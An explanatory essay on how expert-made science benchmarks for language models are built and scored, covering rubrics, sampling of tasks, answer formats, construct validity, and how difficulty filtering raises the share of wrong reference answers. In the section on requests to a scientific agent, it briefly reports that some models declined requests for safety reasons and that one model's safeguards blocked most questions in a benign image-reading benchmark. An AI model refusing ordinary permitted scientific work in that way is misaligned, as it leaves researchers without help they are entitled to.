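# Expert-made benchmarks for language models in specialised sciences: how questions, reference answers and grading criteria determine what is measured

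## What an expert-made benchmark is and how its score arises

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Researchers and developers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence models. Benchmarks for specialised sciences are hard to make because often only someone who works in the field can tell a right answer from a fluent wrong one. Specialists therefore write the questions, reference answers and grading criteria to measure how well a domain language model does the work of their field. The term "domain language model" covers both models trained or adapted for one field and general models used for that field's work.

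Working out why an experiment failed is a routine job in molecular biology. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a set of more than 1,900 biology tasks, turns this job into test questions. A contracted biologist took a laboratory protocol and planted one error, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would make the procedure fail unambiguously. The biologist then described the failure and asked for its cause. The discussion below uses an invented example, in which a protocol for cutting DNA with the enzyme EcoRI gives the temperature as 65 °C instead of 37 °C. The higher temperature disables the enzyme, so the DNA comes out uncut, and the model being tested has to identify the step at fault.

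That question, together with everything a grader needs to mark it, is called an item. The answer that the benchmark's creators treat as correct ("incubate at 37 °C, not 65 °C") is the reference answer. Small details of wording matter. Laurent and colleagues tell the model to name only one important error, because models tend to suggest several changes at once, and a long enough list would usually include the planted error.

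Suppose the biologist also asks the model to explain the failure and plan a repeat. One sentence is no longer enough for a reference answer, so she writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with points, for grading a free-form response. Hers gives four points for naming the temperature, three for explaining that heat disables the enzyme, and three for adding a control sample of DNA that the enzyme is known to cut. The grader judges each criterion as met or not met. A response that names the temperature and adds the control, but never mentions heat damage, earns seven of the ten points. Its normalised rubric score, points awarded divided by points available, is 0.7. The authors may also set a pass threshold, the share of points or criteria that a response must reach to count as a success. This response would pass if the threshold were 70% of the points, but fail if it were 80%.

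### From a field's work to one number

The route from a science to a score runs through a sample of tasks, a key for each task, a model's response, a grader and an average. If "key" stands for whatever the grader holds the response against, be it a reference answer or a rubric, the score over N items is

S = (1/N) × Σ g(responseᵢ, keyᵢ), summed over i = 1 to N

People make a decision at every symbol.

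| Symbol | What it stands for | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| N, i | the items | which parts of the field's work to include, how many tasks to write, which drafts to throw out |
| responseᵢ | what the model returns for item i | which tools and files it gets, how long it may reason, how many attempts count |
| keyᵢ | the reference answer or rubric | what counts as correct, and how many points each part deserves |
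| g | the grading rule | who or what compares response and key, and whether partial credit counts |
| (1/N) Σ | the average | that every item weighs the same |
| S | the score | which ability to name it after |

Some of these choices change the score a lot. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a two-track benchmark from OpenAI. The public Olympiad track has 100 short-answer problems written by former science-olympiad medallists and national coaches. The public Research track has 60 open-ended problems written by doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors, each with a ten-point rubric and a pass mark of seven. With the same items, keys and grader, letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer raised its score from 67.5% to 77.1% on Olympiad and from 18% to 25% on Research.

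Benchmark makers often apply a difficulty filter, which keeps only questions that chosen models or people fail to answer. Wang and colleagues discarded or reworked questions that OpenAI's internal models handled well, so they expect the benchmark to be biased against those models. They also hold back several hundred questions to watch for contamination, which is a model's exposure to test questions, answers or criteria before or during the test. A contaminated response may be correct without showing whether the model could have worked out the answer.

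The choice of grader at the grading step, g, usually depends on cost. An automated judge, a language model that applies the reference answer or the rubric to a response, can replace the specialist; FrontierScience uses GPT-5. The form of g also affects the score. Suppose model A earns six points out of ten on every item, while model B earns ten on half of them and zero on the rest. Model A leads on average normalised rubric score, 60% to 50%, but with a pass threshold of 70%, model B scores 50% and model A scores zero. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for its life-science tasks.

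Averaging scores over all items in a benchmark weights each topic by its number of items. LABBench2 has 400 tasks on biological sequences and 14 on planning a DNA-cloning experiment, so a plain average would count the first group almost thirty times as heavily as the second. Laurent and colleagues report results separately for each family of tasks.

An average score can also be read in two ways. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* of February 2026 defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Readers usually care about generalized accuracy, which is less certain because another draw of questions would have given another score. For a score of 25% on 60 items, the usual 95% interval for generalized accuracy can reach about 11 percentage points either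 side. This interval understates the uncertainty because the calculation treats the items as a random draw from the field, whereas the Research items in FrontierScience come from the specialities of the scientists who happened to contribute.

### Whether the score deserves its name

The last decision in the table, what to call S, is the easiest to make carelessly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it does on a particular mathematics test. No instrument can measure that ability directly. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with personality traits, and Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic paper on it in 1955. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its authors say it measures.

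The EcoRI item might appear under the name "protocol troubleshooting", but a model can solve it by recalling the enzyme's working temperature from a supplier's catalogue. If most of the items are like that, a high score is evidence that the model recalls reaction conditions well, but only weak evidence that it can help a laboratory with its own unpublished methods.

FrontierScience has two tracks, Olympiad and Research, which differ in their questions and grading. A sample Olympiad item in biology describes what happened to a gene's RNA under two drugs and asks which process drives the change; the reference answer is four words long. A sample Research item in physics asks for the behaviour of waves in a magnetised plasma, and its rubric awards points for intermediate equations. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on Olympiad and 25% on Research, so a "FrontierScience score" is ambiguous unless the track is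 named.

The gap alone does not prove that the tracks measure different abilities, because one track may be harder or have a stricter pass mark. A change in the order of the models between tracks would be better evidence. There is a hint of one, since the older GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on Research while trailing it on Olympiad, but with 60 items that tie could easily be luck.

Psychologists use a more systematic check, which is whether scores correlate strongly with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Kearns found that this is complicated to apply to language models because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so the "ability" that a statistical analysis extracts from many benchmarks is often a stand-in for model size. Scores on two science benchmarks may therefore correlate closely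 even if the benchmarks measure different things.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest check of how often benchmark authors deal with these issues. It began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out papers that were plainly off the subject, which left 522. Finally, 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and reported how language models did on it.

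Reviewers filled in a questionnaire on each paper. A second reviewer did the same for a random 46 papers, which gives a measure of inter-rater agreement, or how often independent graders reach the same verdict. This measure is often corrected for the agreement expected by chance. On the corrected scale, known as kappa, 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers averaged 0.524, which is moderate, so the percentages below are best read as approximate.

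Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, though 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". The papers were weaker on sampling, with 55.2% choosing items, at least in part, to cover a defined range of tasks. Only 17.1% drew any items at random, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. While 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of its target, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the other 84% cannot easily tell whether a model's lead is real or due to chance in the choice of questions.

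The review ends in eight recommendations:

- define the ability precisely, including what it leaves out;
- measure that ability and nothing else;
- build a representative sample of tasks;
- acknowledge the limits of any reused data;
- prepare for contamination;
- compare models with statistical methods;
- analyse the errors that models make;
- argue explicitly for the benchmark's construct validity.

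Specialists may find the third least obvious. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score on the exam would not predict how well it handles large ones. They also apply their list to GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic word problems, and judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they are more doubtful about using its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

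These percentages describe practice in academic machine learning more than in expert-made science tests. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and may miss those in specialised journals, and much of the work in the sciences appears in those two places. There is little sign that practice elsewhere was much more settled. In January 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

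### Three formats for an answer

The EcoRI item can take three forms. In multiple choice, the model picks the faulty step from a list. In the short exact format, it is given only the question and must produce "65 °C should be 37 °C", which a grader compares with the reference answer. In free response, it writes a diagnosis and a plan, which a grader checks against the rubric.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade and leave no room for dispute, but picking an answer is a different task from producing one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question. It got 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test where blind guessing gives 10%. The options can give away the answer. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), "soda" is the only drink on the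 list, which is enough to make it the best guess. Similarly, if three options for the EcoRI item named reagents and one named a temperature, a model could get it right without knowing any biology.

Short exact answers close that loophole, and recent language models can check whether they match the reference answer. On hard mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues compared several grading methods with a rule-based checker, using a chance-corrected measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.26 for multiple choice and 0.97 for a small language model given the reference answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, already uses this kind of matching. However, each question must have one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues had to remove more than half of their questions because they were too vague without their options or had several right answers. This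 changed the sample, as the remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics. Similarly, Wang and colleagues put more physics and chemistry than biology into the Olympiad track because those subjects more readily yield answers that are a number or an expression.

Models usually score lower when they have to answer without multiple-choice options. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by more than 20 points among the questions that passed Chandak and colleagues' filter. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electric power industry, found a drop of about 27 points on questions about its sector, where leading models had scored 83% to 86% on multiple choice. EPRI rewrote only a subset of the questions in open form, so the choice of questions may explain some of that drop.

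It is less clear whether the ranking of models also changes. Several of the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues compared changed rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 news questions to six models in both formats and found the same ranking in each. A ranking of six models has less room to change than one of 17, and the questions were about news rather than science, but the result is a reason not to assume that multiple choice always misleads about which model is better.

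Science benchmarks have moved towards free-response questions graded with a rubric. One reason is that models now score near the maximum on older tests. GPT-4 scored 39% on the multiple-choice test GPQA in November 2023, against an expert baseline of 70%, and two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%. I think the nature of scientific work is a stronger reason.

A researcher who asks why an experiment failed wants the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and two competent colleagues may give different good answers. Converting such answers to multiple choice distorts them. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a procedure in which a second model maps an agent's open answer onto a list of choices. The score then depends more on how well the answer fits an option than on whether the analysis supports it. No rubric is necessary when a program can test the result directly. Laurent and colleagues,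 for example, check a model's design for copying a stretch of DNA by simulating the reaction, and accept any design that works, but most scientific writing cannot be tested this way.

Grading with a rubric has drawbacks. *ProfBench* (2025), which covers chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, has only 80 tasks, and the paper explains that each one takes a long time and that suitable specialists are hard to recruit. Wang and colleagues concede that a rubric is less objective than checking a single number and depends on the ability of the judging model. *K-Bench* (2026) relies even more on the judge. It takes real requests from users and has a judge rate the work from 0 to 10 on each dimension of one general rubric, where 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept it with minor edits. Because the rubric is the same for every item, the judge has to know what such a scientist would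 accept.

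## Where the tasks come from

A benchmark maker hired the biologist who planted the fault in the EcoRI protocol, whereas the requests in *K-Bench* came from people who wanted their own problems solved. Most ways of obtaining tasks fall between these two, and each covers a different part of a field's work. Nobody has a list of everything that scientists in a field do, so benchmark makers can't draw tasks from one at random, as a statistician would want. They use what they can get, such as specialists' memories, code and notebooks, or a software company's usage logs.

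### Specialists writing to a target

Specialists wrote the 161 questions in *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) from their own experience. The questions are about images that life scientists interpret at work, including gels, microscope pictures and flow cytometry plots, which show how many cells carry a given marker. Lau and colleagues set a target share for each kind of image, based on surveys of experts about common workflows. Whenever one kind fell short, they asked the relevant specialists for more questions. Of the 31 contributors, 74% had worked as researchers in industry for more than six years.

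The finished set is divided almost evenly among seven kinds of image, with 20 to 23 questions on each and only seven questions on anything else. Laboratories are unlikely to divide their time so equally, so the surveys probably influenced which kinds of image were included more than how many questions each kind received.

To check whether the questions resembled real work, Lau and colleagues had specialists rate tasks that other people had written, without telling them where each task came from. The tasks included 118 image questions on biology, medicine and chemistry from Humanity's Last Exam, which collected its questions through an open call. Although Lau and colleagues had built VIALS to resemble professional work, the raters thought that only 63% of its images did, compared with 22% for Humanity's Last Exam. One flow cytometry question from Humanity's Last Exam, for example, shows three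 histograms and asks which antibody stained all the cells. A VIALS question on the same technique asks for the difference between the highest and lowest yield of a type of immune cell after correcting for background, which a researcher might calculate to find out whether a treatment had worked.

VIALS tests whether a model can read an image to answer a question that someone else has framed. The best models answered only 26.5% of the questions correctly, and 83% to 93% of errors, depending on the model, came from misreading the image rather than from faulty arithmetic or biology. This is decent evidence that the benchmark tests image reading, as its name implies. It does not test whether a model can decide when to make an image or what to do after reading it. Scientific software generated some of the blots, plasmid maps and evolutionary trees. Specialists confirmed that these looked realistic,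 but a generated blot is likely to contain only the kinds of flaw that its maker thought of.

To choose sources for one part of LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues had a language model go through 1,000 recent biology preprints and record which databases the researchers had taken data from or sent data to. The most common ones, plus some that in-house experts added, made up a list of 43 sources for specialists to write questions about. A count like this depends less on anyone's impression of the field than asking people would, but it would miss a database that biologists consult every day without mentioning it in their papers.

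### Workflows that researchers bring themselves

A specialist who writes a question from memory has to simplify. An alternative is to use existing research unchanged, with its data and code. Researchers at Stanford University lead Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of workflows that scientists contribute from their own research. It tests AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act on the results. Anyone can publicly propose a task. Reviewers approved 464 of 920 proposals, contributors submitted 386 tasks for review, and version 0.1 includes 70 of them.

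Reviewers accept a task only if a program can check the result, the work is scientifically realistic, and the best current agents do not already solve it easily. These conditions shape the sample. Of the 70 tasks, 17 come from the mathematical sciences and only two from chemistry. This is roughly what one would expect, since a program can check a proof or an optimum, but much of chemistry requires laboratory work. The sample also depends on who volunteered. Ecology and evolution, climate science and oceanography have one task each, so the overall score does not show how well an agent would do in any of them.

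Terminal-Bench-Science deliberately leaves out some of the work scientists do. Its developers hope that agents will take over demanding and time-consuming workflows, so that scientists can spend more time defining questions, forming hypotheses and interpreting results. The top score on version 0.1, 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, therefore measures how well an agent carries out an analysis that a scientist has already decided is worth doing.

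Published studies offer similar material without the need for volunteers. In each of the 20 tasks in *BixBench3* (2026), an agent receives the raw data from a computational biology study, 67 GB on average, and must reconstruct the analysis. A program compares 138 outputs with the published ones and passes those close enough to preserve the main biological interpretation. This tolerance matters because two competent analysts would rarely get identical numbers. Published studies are skewed towards successful analyses, since those that lead nowhere seldom get published.

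### Edits to published protocols

Biologists often have to change a published protocol before they can use it. Benchling, which makes software for laboratory work, has many of the changed versions. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared 96 published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted on Benchling for their own experiments. The team drafted a question and a rubric from each difference, had at least two scientists with doctorates review each task, and kept 149.

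BenchBench-Protocol argues for using real changes because specialists who invent a change tend to come up with a plausible one, while real changes also depend on which reagents are available, which instruments are free and what earlier experiments showed. It makes this point about LABBench2 and about LifeSciBench, OpenAI's set of tasks by life scientists. For example, the fault in the EcoRI item is a temperature that contradicts the supplier's catalogue. A real edit might instead replace EcoRI with another enzyme because the lab had run out of EcoRI. The new enzyme may need a different buffer, and it may leave DNA ends that no longer fit the piece the scientist wants to attach. A good answer has to account for how the change affects later steps, and the rubrics in BenchBench-Protocol give points for doing so.

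However, only the edit is real, and someone had to reconstruct the question that the scientist might have asked. Only 14 of the 149 questions are mainly about adapting a procedure, while 38 are mainly about checking a plan and 35 about interpreting a measurement or result. Sivakumar and colleagues also selected for difficulty, and they warn that scores may not reflect performance on the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work. This limitation matters because the benchmark's main attraction is its closeness to practice. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the rubric points and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%, but all of them might score higher on routine edits.

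### Requests to a scientific agent

*K-Bench* comes closest to the statistician's ideal of sampling tasks at random from a list. K-Dense, the company that built it, runs an online scientific agent and drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 user sessions. It took the first message from each, word for word, with any attached files. The messages range from a single line to about a thousand words, and 70% of those in the final set came with attachments. The review by Bean and colleagues showed that few benchmarks use any random sampling.

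The list covers what K-Dense's users ask for, which is only part of what scientists do. People bring an agent the work they think it can handle and the data they are willing to upload. Confidential results are therefore probably rare, and an online agent can't do physical lab work such as pipetting. Life sciences and clinical or health topics account for 59 requests each, compared with 17 for chemistry, drugs and materials combined.

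K-Dense also removed 22 of the 200 sessions because at least one of the nine models had not completed them. This makes the comparison fair, since every model's average covers the same tasks. But several models decline some requests for safety reasons, so the removals are unlikely to be random, and research on dangerous pathogens may well be under-represented. Similarly, Lau and colleagues could not score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on VIALS because its safeguards blocked most of the questions.

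### Laboratory records

An edit or a request captures one moment in a project, while a laboratory's records also show what happened afterwards. A benchmark maker can therefore give a model the records up to a chosen point, ask it what to do next, and compare its answer with what the laboratory eventually found.

Wan and Zhu (2026) drew the 52 tasks in *TwinLab-Bench* from about 375 candidate sources, including open notebooks, raw instrument files and papers with their supplementary data. An agent receives the data, protocols and interim conclusions that the original laboratory had at a chosen point in its work, then designs its own experiments and submits a report. In one task, based on an open notebook, soap in the buffer produces what looks like a protein signal from cells.

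The difficulty is supplying results for experiments that the laboratory may never have run. Wan and Zhu gave this job to a second agent with access to the full record. If the laboratory did the experiment, the agent returns the recorded result. If not, it runs a small program fitted to that laboratory's measurements, which works only for conditions close to those measured. When Wan and Zhu replayed requests that the real laboratories had made, this agent departed from the record 2% of the time, compared with 41% for a language model given only the task description.

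Each experiment uses up part of a budget. For most tasks, the budget is one to three times what is needed for the expert route, a series of experiments taken from the record that leads to the answer. When replayed, the expert route averages 97.8 points out of 100, compared with 45.0 for the best model, Claude Fable 5.2. The 97.8 shows that the tasks can be solved in the simulated laboratory, but it is not a human baseline, because the route comes from people who had already found the answer. Experiments are also necessary to pass, since the two models that Wan and Zhu tested without a budget passed none of the tasks.

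Tasks from this source cover experimental judgement, which VIALS and Terminal-Bench-Science leave out. They come only from laboratories with open records, and most concern problems that somebody eventually solved, because the hidden answer usually comes from a later notebook entry, publication, correction or reanalysis. In some tasks, however, the correct conclusion is that the budget is too small to settle the question.

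Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) start from similar records. Their *LabBench* (distinct from the older LAB-Bench) takes 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics up to a decision point and grades an agent mainly on whether it reaches the laboratory's own decision. That decision is a weaker standard than a later finding, because the laboratory may have chosen badly or chosen one of several good options. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. All three researchers work at Gamow Labs, which offers to produce such tasks for partners.

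To check whether those criteria were reasonable, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. The model then got all five right. This suggests that the decisions can be reached from the records, although there was only one run per task and some hints gave away a lot. One hint was to put first the experiment that would separate a cause from a bystander, which is close to stating how the laboratory had chosen.

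### Results that nobody would publish

Laboratory records also contain failures, which rarely appear in papers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that everyday work with biological samples involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks based on figures chosen for papers may miss. For example, published gels are usually ones that came out well, and a model that reads them correctly may still struggle with a smeared one.

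*AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, reports that OpenAI compiled the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The tasks include gels, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings, and they test whether a model can spot errors and judge if the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, up from 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On one plate, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high.

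This realism probably limits the range of tasks. An enzyme company often runs gels and grows bacteria, but it has little reason to work with patients, field samples or whole animals.

### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

LAB-Bench and LABBench2 come from overlapping teams and cover mostly the same families of tasks, so they show more clearly than benchmarks with different subjects and makers how changing the presentation of the work affects scores. Rodriques (2024) announced LAB-Bench with 2,457 questions in eight categories and the stated aim of testing the tasks needed for research rather than knowledge. Laurent and colleagues now describe several of its features as concessions. Answers were multiple choice because that made grading easier. DNA sequences appeared as text in the prompt because models of the time could do little with files or databases. Figures appeared without the rest of the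 paper. On some parts, models have since come close to the maximum score or passed the human score.

LABBench2 drops the answer options and changes the context and content as well.

| Task family | LAB-Bench | LABBench2 | What the new context or content mainly alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures and tables | the image alone | the image, the whole paper, or no source | the ability: without the image, the model must also find the evidence |
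| DNA sequences | text in the prompt | text in the prompt, a file, or a search | a file changes little; a search adds an ability |
| Databases | specific entries | rarer information from more sources | difficulty, and how far memory can replace a search |
| Protocols | a planted error | longer protocols, some as published documents | mostly difficulty |
| DNA cloning | one narrow aspect of a plan | the complete plan, which a program tests | the ability: designing a plan instead of judging one |

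Accuracy fell for every model in every matching family, by 26 to 46 percentage points. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to open answers and more realistic contexts. Both are likely causes, but the comparison does not show how much each contributed, because most of the questions are also new and some may be harder.

Removing the answer options probably accounts for a good part of the drop in scores, partly because models can no longer gain points by guessing. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 70% on multiple choice and 60% without options. Options also help a model that partly knows the answer. If removing them lowers scores on biology questions as much as on GPQA-Diamond, where Chandak and colleagues found a drop of more than 20 points, the change in format could explain most of the smallest drop in LABBench2 and nearly half of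 the largest.

LABBench2 itself contains better evidence for the effect of context. Its 101 figures and 100 tables each come in three versions. In the first, the model sees the image. In the second, it gets the whole paper and has to locate the right figure or table. In the third, it gets neither and has to find the paper as well. Scores fell from the first version to the second and again to the third, even though the figure or table to be read stayed the same. Laurent and colleagues found the models impressive at reading an isolated figure but much weaker at finding it. A low score on the third version is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot read figures.

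DNA sequences allow a similar check. Models that accept files did nearly as well when the sequence came in a file, which is more realistic, as when it was in the prompt. They did very poorly when they had to retrieve the sequence themselves. On the cloning tasks, where sequences often exceed 3,000 letters, two models with tools appeared to do better with files than with the sequence in the prompt, but there were so few of these tasks that the difference may be due to chance.

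Laurent and colleagues tested each model with and without web search and the ability to run code. Without search, a model can only answer a retrieval question from memory, so every retrieval task tests recall in one condition and searching in the other. Search helped a lot with questions about papers, patents and clinical trials. It helped much less with databases and supplementary files, where a model may find the right source but fail to extract the information.

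### What self-contained, gradeable and short tasks leave out

All these benchmarks, including the most realistic, leave something out so that each task can stand alone and be graded. In LABBench2, the specialists had to make sure that only the intended source could answer a question and that no other source contradicted the answer. Without this rule, two models could give different but defensible answers. But the rule also excludes every question on which sources conflict, and weighing conflicting papers is a large part of reading the literature. The protocol tasks have a similar restriction because each planted error must cause an unambiguous failure, whereas a failed experiment in a real laboratory can have two causes, or a cause that is never found.

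The tasks also omit back-and-forth conversation. *K-Bench* discards everything after the user's first message, and BenchBench-Protocol allows a single reply. Sivakumar and colleagues note that real use nearly always takes several turns, in which scientists explain what reagents, instruments and time they have. A colleague told that an EcoRI digest had failed would first ask how old the enzyme was. Models might score higher if they could ask such questions, but they might also be bad at asking them, a weakness that a single-reply benchmark cannot detect.

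The designers know this and have reasons for accepting it. Terminal-Bench-Science requires results that a program can verify because, without reliable evaluation, nobody can tell whether agents are improving. K-Bench calls the usual preference for scorable tasks defensible but departs from it, and has neither reference answers nor a human baseline to check its judges against. RealClawBench takes tasks from real sessions with a coding agent and keeps only those for which its developers could write an automatic check. Its scores are easier to trust, but they cover only the checkable part of what users wanted.

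Laurent and colleagues offer a more ambitious defence, saying that they chose abilities that are easy to measure yet fundamental, and that real research tasks combine such abilities. This is a fair reason to expect a model that lacks these abilities to fail at a research task. It is much less certain that a model that has them will succeed. If a project needs ten steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nobody catches them. Someone usually catches a few errors, so this figure is too low.

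Another gap is that somebody has to decide which piece comes next. Reilly and colleagues found that agents met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. The exact numbers are weak evidence because they come from 20 tasks and one company's idea of a good decision. Still, the difference suggests that choosing is a separate ability, which a benchmark made of ready-framed questions will not measure.

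Physical work is the largest omission, mainly because of the time and money it requires. DeepTech深科技 also describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, a project that connected seven models to automated laboratories and ran 4,079 real experiments. On tasks such as mixing solutions to match a target colour, GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 in simulation and 16.46 with real equipment. The experiments took 46,626 minutes of machine time, or about 32 days, even though the team had picked solution chemistry because it is cheap, quick and easy to repeat. Experiments with growing cells would take far longer.

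## Reference answers and the effect of keeping only hard questions

An automated laboratory shows directly whether an experiment worked, but answers to a written question can only be checked against its reference answer, which specialists sometimes get wrong. Suppose the biologist who wrote the EcoRI item had given the enzyme's working temperature as 30 °C instead of the correct 37 °C. Every good model would answer 37 °C, the grader would mark all of them wrong, and the item would look very hard.

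One such mistake does little harm in a large benchmark. But if benchmark makers keep only the questions that models fail, they keep nearly all of these mistakes and discard most of the sound questions. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the two best-known sets of hard science questions, differ a lot in how well they guard against this.

### GPQA: outsiders as the filter

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023, with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a doctorate in the field, or were working towards one, wrote the questions. Two other specialists in the same field then tried each question, and the writer could revise it after feedback from the first. Finally, three skilled people from other fields attempted it with access to the web. Rein and colleagues used these last attempts to filter for difficulty, because they wanted questions that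 a specialist could answer but a clever person with a search engine could not.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue from a company that tests models independently, reports human scores of 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts. OpenAI uses a slightly higher expert baseline of 70%. An expert score so far below 100% is a reason to doubt the reference answers as well as the experts, because either may be wrong when they disagree. Rein and colleagues put the expert score at 74% after setting aside clear mistakes that the experts later recognised, but about a quarter of the experts' answers still differed from the reference answers.

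Most developers report results on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. For a wrong reference answer to get into this subset, both specialists would usually have to make the same mistake as the question's writer.

### Humanity's Last Exam: models as the filter

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models to filter questions by difficulty. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised the project. Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. About a quarter are multiple choice and the rest need a short exact answer. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

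Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text questions went to those four and two more. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

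Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each remaining question one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor improve it. In a later round, the organisers and reviewers chose the final set. Contributors had to supply a worked explanation of the answer, but reviewers did not have to verify it fully if that would take more than five minutes. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A reviewer who does not study bird anatomy could hardly find and read the right paper in five minutes, so accepting the answer largely means trusting the contributor.

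A $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. These rewards attracted qualified people but also gave them a reason to keep adjusting a question until the models failed. An honest mistake in the contributor's answer would also make it easier for a question to get past the models.

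Phan and colleagues knew the review had limits and kept correcting the set after its release. They invited the public to report errors, hired students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions whose answers were easy to find with a web search. This work reduced the public set from 2,700 questions to 2,500 by April 2025, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard page kept by Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs. The independent checks described below mostly concern errors that remained after these corrections.

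### Why the filter concentrates wrong answers

Keeping only the questions that models fail can raise the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose specialists draft 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong reference answer. If the models used as a filter solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 760 of these drop out and 190 remain. If no model gives any of the wrong reference answers, all 50 faulty questions remain too. About 21% of the 240 remaining questions are then faulty, compared with 5% of the drafts.

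In general, let e be the share of drafts with a wrong reference answer, and s the share of sound questions that the filtering models solve. A share e of the drafts is faulty and passes the filter, while a share (1 − e)(1 − s) is sound and passes. Therefore

share wrong after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

With e = 5% and s = 80%, this is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%. The table below gives the result for other values. All these figures are illustrations, not estimates for any benchmark.

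| Sound questions that the models solve (s) | 2% of drafts wrong | 5% of drafts wrong | 10% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 80% | 9% | 21% | 36% |
| 90% | 17% | 34% | 53% |
| 95% | 29% | 51% | 69% |

When a benchmark keeps only the questions that models fail, the share with wrong reference answers rises as models improve, even if specialists are as careful as before. If 5% of the drafts have wrong reference answers and models solve 95% of the sound ones, about half of the questions that remain have wrong reference answers. Filtering with several models has the same effect as filtering with one stronger model, because the filter removes a sound question if any of them solves it.

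The formula assumes that models never match a wrong reference answer. In practice they sometimes will, because they guess the same option or share the specialist's misconception. If models match a fifth of the wrong answers, the filter removes 10 of the 50 faulty questions in the example, and their share of the remaining questions falls from 21% to 17%. The change is small, so the assumption does not matter much unless specialists and models tend to make the same mistakes.

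Human review after the filter helps more, but in the example reviewers would need to find 40 of the 50 faulty questions to bring the error rate back down to 5%. In general, to undo the filter's effect on the error rate, they need to catch a share s of the wrong answers, the same as the share of sound questions that the models solve. Reviewers with a five-minute limit are unlikely to manage that for questions at the edge of their own field.

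For HLE, 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions, a success rate of less than one in five, which suggests a severe filter. This rate is not the share of distinct questions that passed, because one question could account for several attempts. If it were, and every faulty question passed, a 3% error rate among the drafts would become about 16% before human review.

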